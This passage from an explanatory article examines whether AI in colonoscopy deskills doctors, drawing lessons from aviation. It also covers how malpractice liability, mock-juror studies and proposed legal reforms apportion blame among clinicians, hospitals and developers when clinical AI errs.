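The last row of the table is also hard to explain by deskilling alone. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before they started using it, although that difference could be chance. If it is not, either the AI helped too little to make up for the skill the doctors had lost, or fewer of the later patients had adenomas.

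Five of the 19 doctors accounted for about two-thirds of the fall, and the fall was largest at the centres that started with the highest rates. The researchers acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to drop back by chance.

The number of advanced adenomas doctors found hardly changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before to 0.063 after. These are the adenomas most likely to become cancer. Doctors found six cancers before and eight after. Advanced adenomas and cancers were both too rare for firm conclusions, but there is no sign that the doctors began to miss the most dangerous growths.

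If the effect is real, it probably has more to do with attention than with lost knowledge. These doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten so much in three months. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was also looking for polyps. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI to mark a polyp may search less actively when it is off.

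Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Doctors who can rely on a tool for one part of a task may pay more attention to other parts, such as exposing every fold of the bowel. They consider this shift safe if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

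### What later studies found

Two larger studies found no deskilling. In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

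| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven with up to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse once they no longer had it, but the experienced doctors' results are also consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The study excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding those.

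Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. They tested doctors after taking the AI away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days.

The Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) is a closer comparison with Poland, because half of the examination rooms had AI and doctors kept using it throughout. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, and *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. This is some evidence against lasting harm, but gains from three years of practice could have hidden a modest loss, and all the doctors worked at one centre.

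The evidence for trainees is thinner. Ong, Merle and colleagues, in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, worry about "never skilling", in which young doctors never learn to do the task without AI. They suggest restricting trainees' access to AI until they have basic competence. But Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied only six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised robotic stitching while AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take, and they kept their advantage when they worked without the guidance.

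The purpose of the software may explain some of the difference. Trainees can imitate an expert when software shows them how the expert moves, but they may have less reason to learn how to search when software finds the polyp for them.

### What pilots do about lost skill

Airlines faced this problem decades before hospitals did. Ong and colleagues, a team of doctors and flight safety specialists, describe an automation paradox, in which automation erodes pilots' skills and makes them depend on it even more. In 2013 the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on an automatic system to control the plane's speed, which they had set up incorrectly. They didn't notice in time that the plane was flying too slowly, and it crashed in San Francisco.

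Airlines now encourage pilots to fly by hand when the weather is good or the workload is low. Pilots also practise emergencies in simulators, for 48 hours every three years under European Union rules. Ong and colleagues propose similar measures for medicine:

- a minimum amount of work without AI
- regular tests of clinicians' unaided performance
- simulations in which the AI fails
- unannounced breaks from the AI

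If AI helps doctors detect disease, patients are worse off when doctors practise without it. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, doctors would miss adenomas in about eight extra patients for every 100 colonoscopies they did as practice. But if experienced doctors gain as little from AI as they did in Norway, practising without it would make almost no difference to patients. Radiologists can avoid the problem by practising on old scans with known answers, which would also show whether their unaided accuracy was slipping. Britain already tests the people who grade images in its diabetic eye screening programme.

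The comparison with aviation is imperfect. An automatic landing system has certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, beyond which pilots must not use it. A language model may give a confident wrong answer without warning, so a doctor may not know when to take over.

Some skills may also stop being necessary. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, told Newsweek's AI Health Summit of an earlier worry that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). Fifteen or 20 years later, they could handle many complications without opening the abdomen. His argument is persuasive for skills that better technology has replaced, but it doesn't apply to skills that doctors need to check the technology, such as a radiologist's ability to find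 tumours that the AI misses.

### How a clinician can be sued either way

Patients who sue a clinician for negligence usually have to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the accepted standard, and thereby caused them harm. Courts rely on experts to say what the standard was. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, explain that liability is contentious when a clinician follows AI advice that turns out to be wrong. The law doesn't generally excuse a clinician merely because the mistake originated in the AI's advice.

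*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a doctor can be exposed to liability whether they follow an AI system or override it. A 75-year-old with a history of stomach or bowel bleeding has a small clot in the lungs. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without drugs. If the doctor follows the AI and the patient bleeds to death, the family can argue that the bleeding history made the danger obvious. If the doctor overrides the AI and the clot kills the patient, the family can point to the correct recommendation in the record.

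A doctor who faces a claim won't necessarily lose it. Guidelines don't settle this case, and in England a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support the decision and it has a logical basis. Either choice could pass that test. The doctor's best protection is a record of the reasons, such as the earlier bleeding or the patient's fear of the drugs.

Pozzi and colleagues criticise simple rules under which the doctor always defers to the AI, always overrules it or always asks a colleague. The AI may have learned from thousands of similar patients, while the doctor may know something that isn't in any record. Asking a colleague also takes time, which is already short.

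Courts are also likely to hear more cases about failed overrides than successful ones, because when a doctor rejects wrong advice and the patient does well, there is no harm to sue over.

### What mock jurors decided

Experiments suggest how jurors might judge these decisions. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice. Accepting advice to give standard care made a doctor look more reasonable, but rejecting advice to give unusual care did not.

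Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested missed diagnoses, in *NEJM AI*. They described a radiologist who had overlooked either a brain bleed or a cancer, and changed only what 1,334 American adults learned about the AI. These are the shares who sided with the patient:

| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
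| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged the radiologist much more harshly for rejecting a correct flag, although the patient and the scan were the same. This gives radiologists a reason to act even on flags they doubt. Telling participants about the AI's false alarms removed the effect for the bleed, but the change for cancer was smaller and could be due to chance. Hospitals that measure how often their AI is wrong may therefore also help their doctors in court.

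These participants read short descriptions on their own, whereas real jurors hear from experts and deliberate together, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often patients would win.

Courts have provided little guidance. Mello and Guha (2024, *New England Journal of Medicine*) searched American decisions and found about 50 in which patients blamed physical injuries on health care software. Few of these involved AI. Many malpractice claims also end in settlements, which set no precedent.

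### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the system and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. The pilots received much of the public blame, although the automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

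Giorgetti and colleagues describe how a clinic could put doctors in the same position by asking them only to confirm or flag an AI's results, and giving them so many patients that they only have time to agree. When the software makes a serious mistake, the record contains a doctor's approval, even though the clinic designed the arrangement.

A court can divide the blame among the doctor, the hospital and the developer. Giorgetti and colleagues worry that the doctor will still bear too much of it for the amount of control they had. American law can add to the imbalance, because under the "learned intermediary" rule a maker of drugs or devices generally meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. Having a doctor review the AI's output may therefore reduce the developer's legal risk even if the doctor has no time to use the warning.

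### Moving liability to hospitals and developers

Under one proposal, hospitals would pay for all the harm that AI causes in their care. Many hospitals, including those in the English NHS, already pay for the negligence of the doctors they employ, but claimants usually have to show that a particular person or the hospital itself was at fault. The proposal would remove that requirement. New Zealand goes further, with a public scheme that compensates patients for many treatment injuries regardless of fault.

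A directive the European Union adopted in 2024 makes it easier to sue developers. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Patients will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. A court can presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

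But a wrong answer does not necessarily mean the system is defective. A mammography system with a sensitivity of 80% misses one cancer in five even when it works as its maker promised. A patient would have a stronger case if the system had done much worse than promised on images from her clinic's machine, but showing that would require access to the clinic's records.

The threat of a lawsuit is a weak reason for a radiologist to spend longer on any one mammogram. In the screening example at the start, about one cleared woman in 800 had a missed cancer, and only some of those women would sue. A tired radiologist can save half a minute on every mammogram and will probably never face a claim. This weakens the main objection to moving liability away from clinicians, which is that they might then check less carefully. A whole programme misses far more cancers than any one radiologist, so it has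 much more to gain from choosing better software or allowing more time.

Clinicians would still have other reasons to be careful, including their licences and their concern for patients. A hospital could also discipline a doctor who was given enough time for a check but skipped it. But if most of its doctors missed the same AI errors in test cases, the hospital would have good reason to change the workload or the software before blaming any of them.
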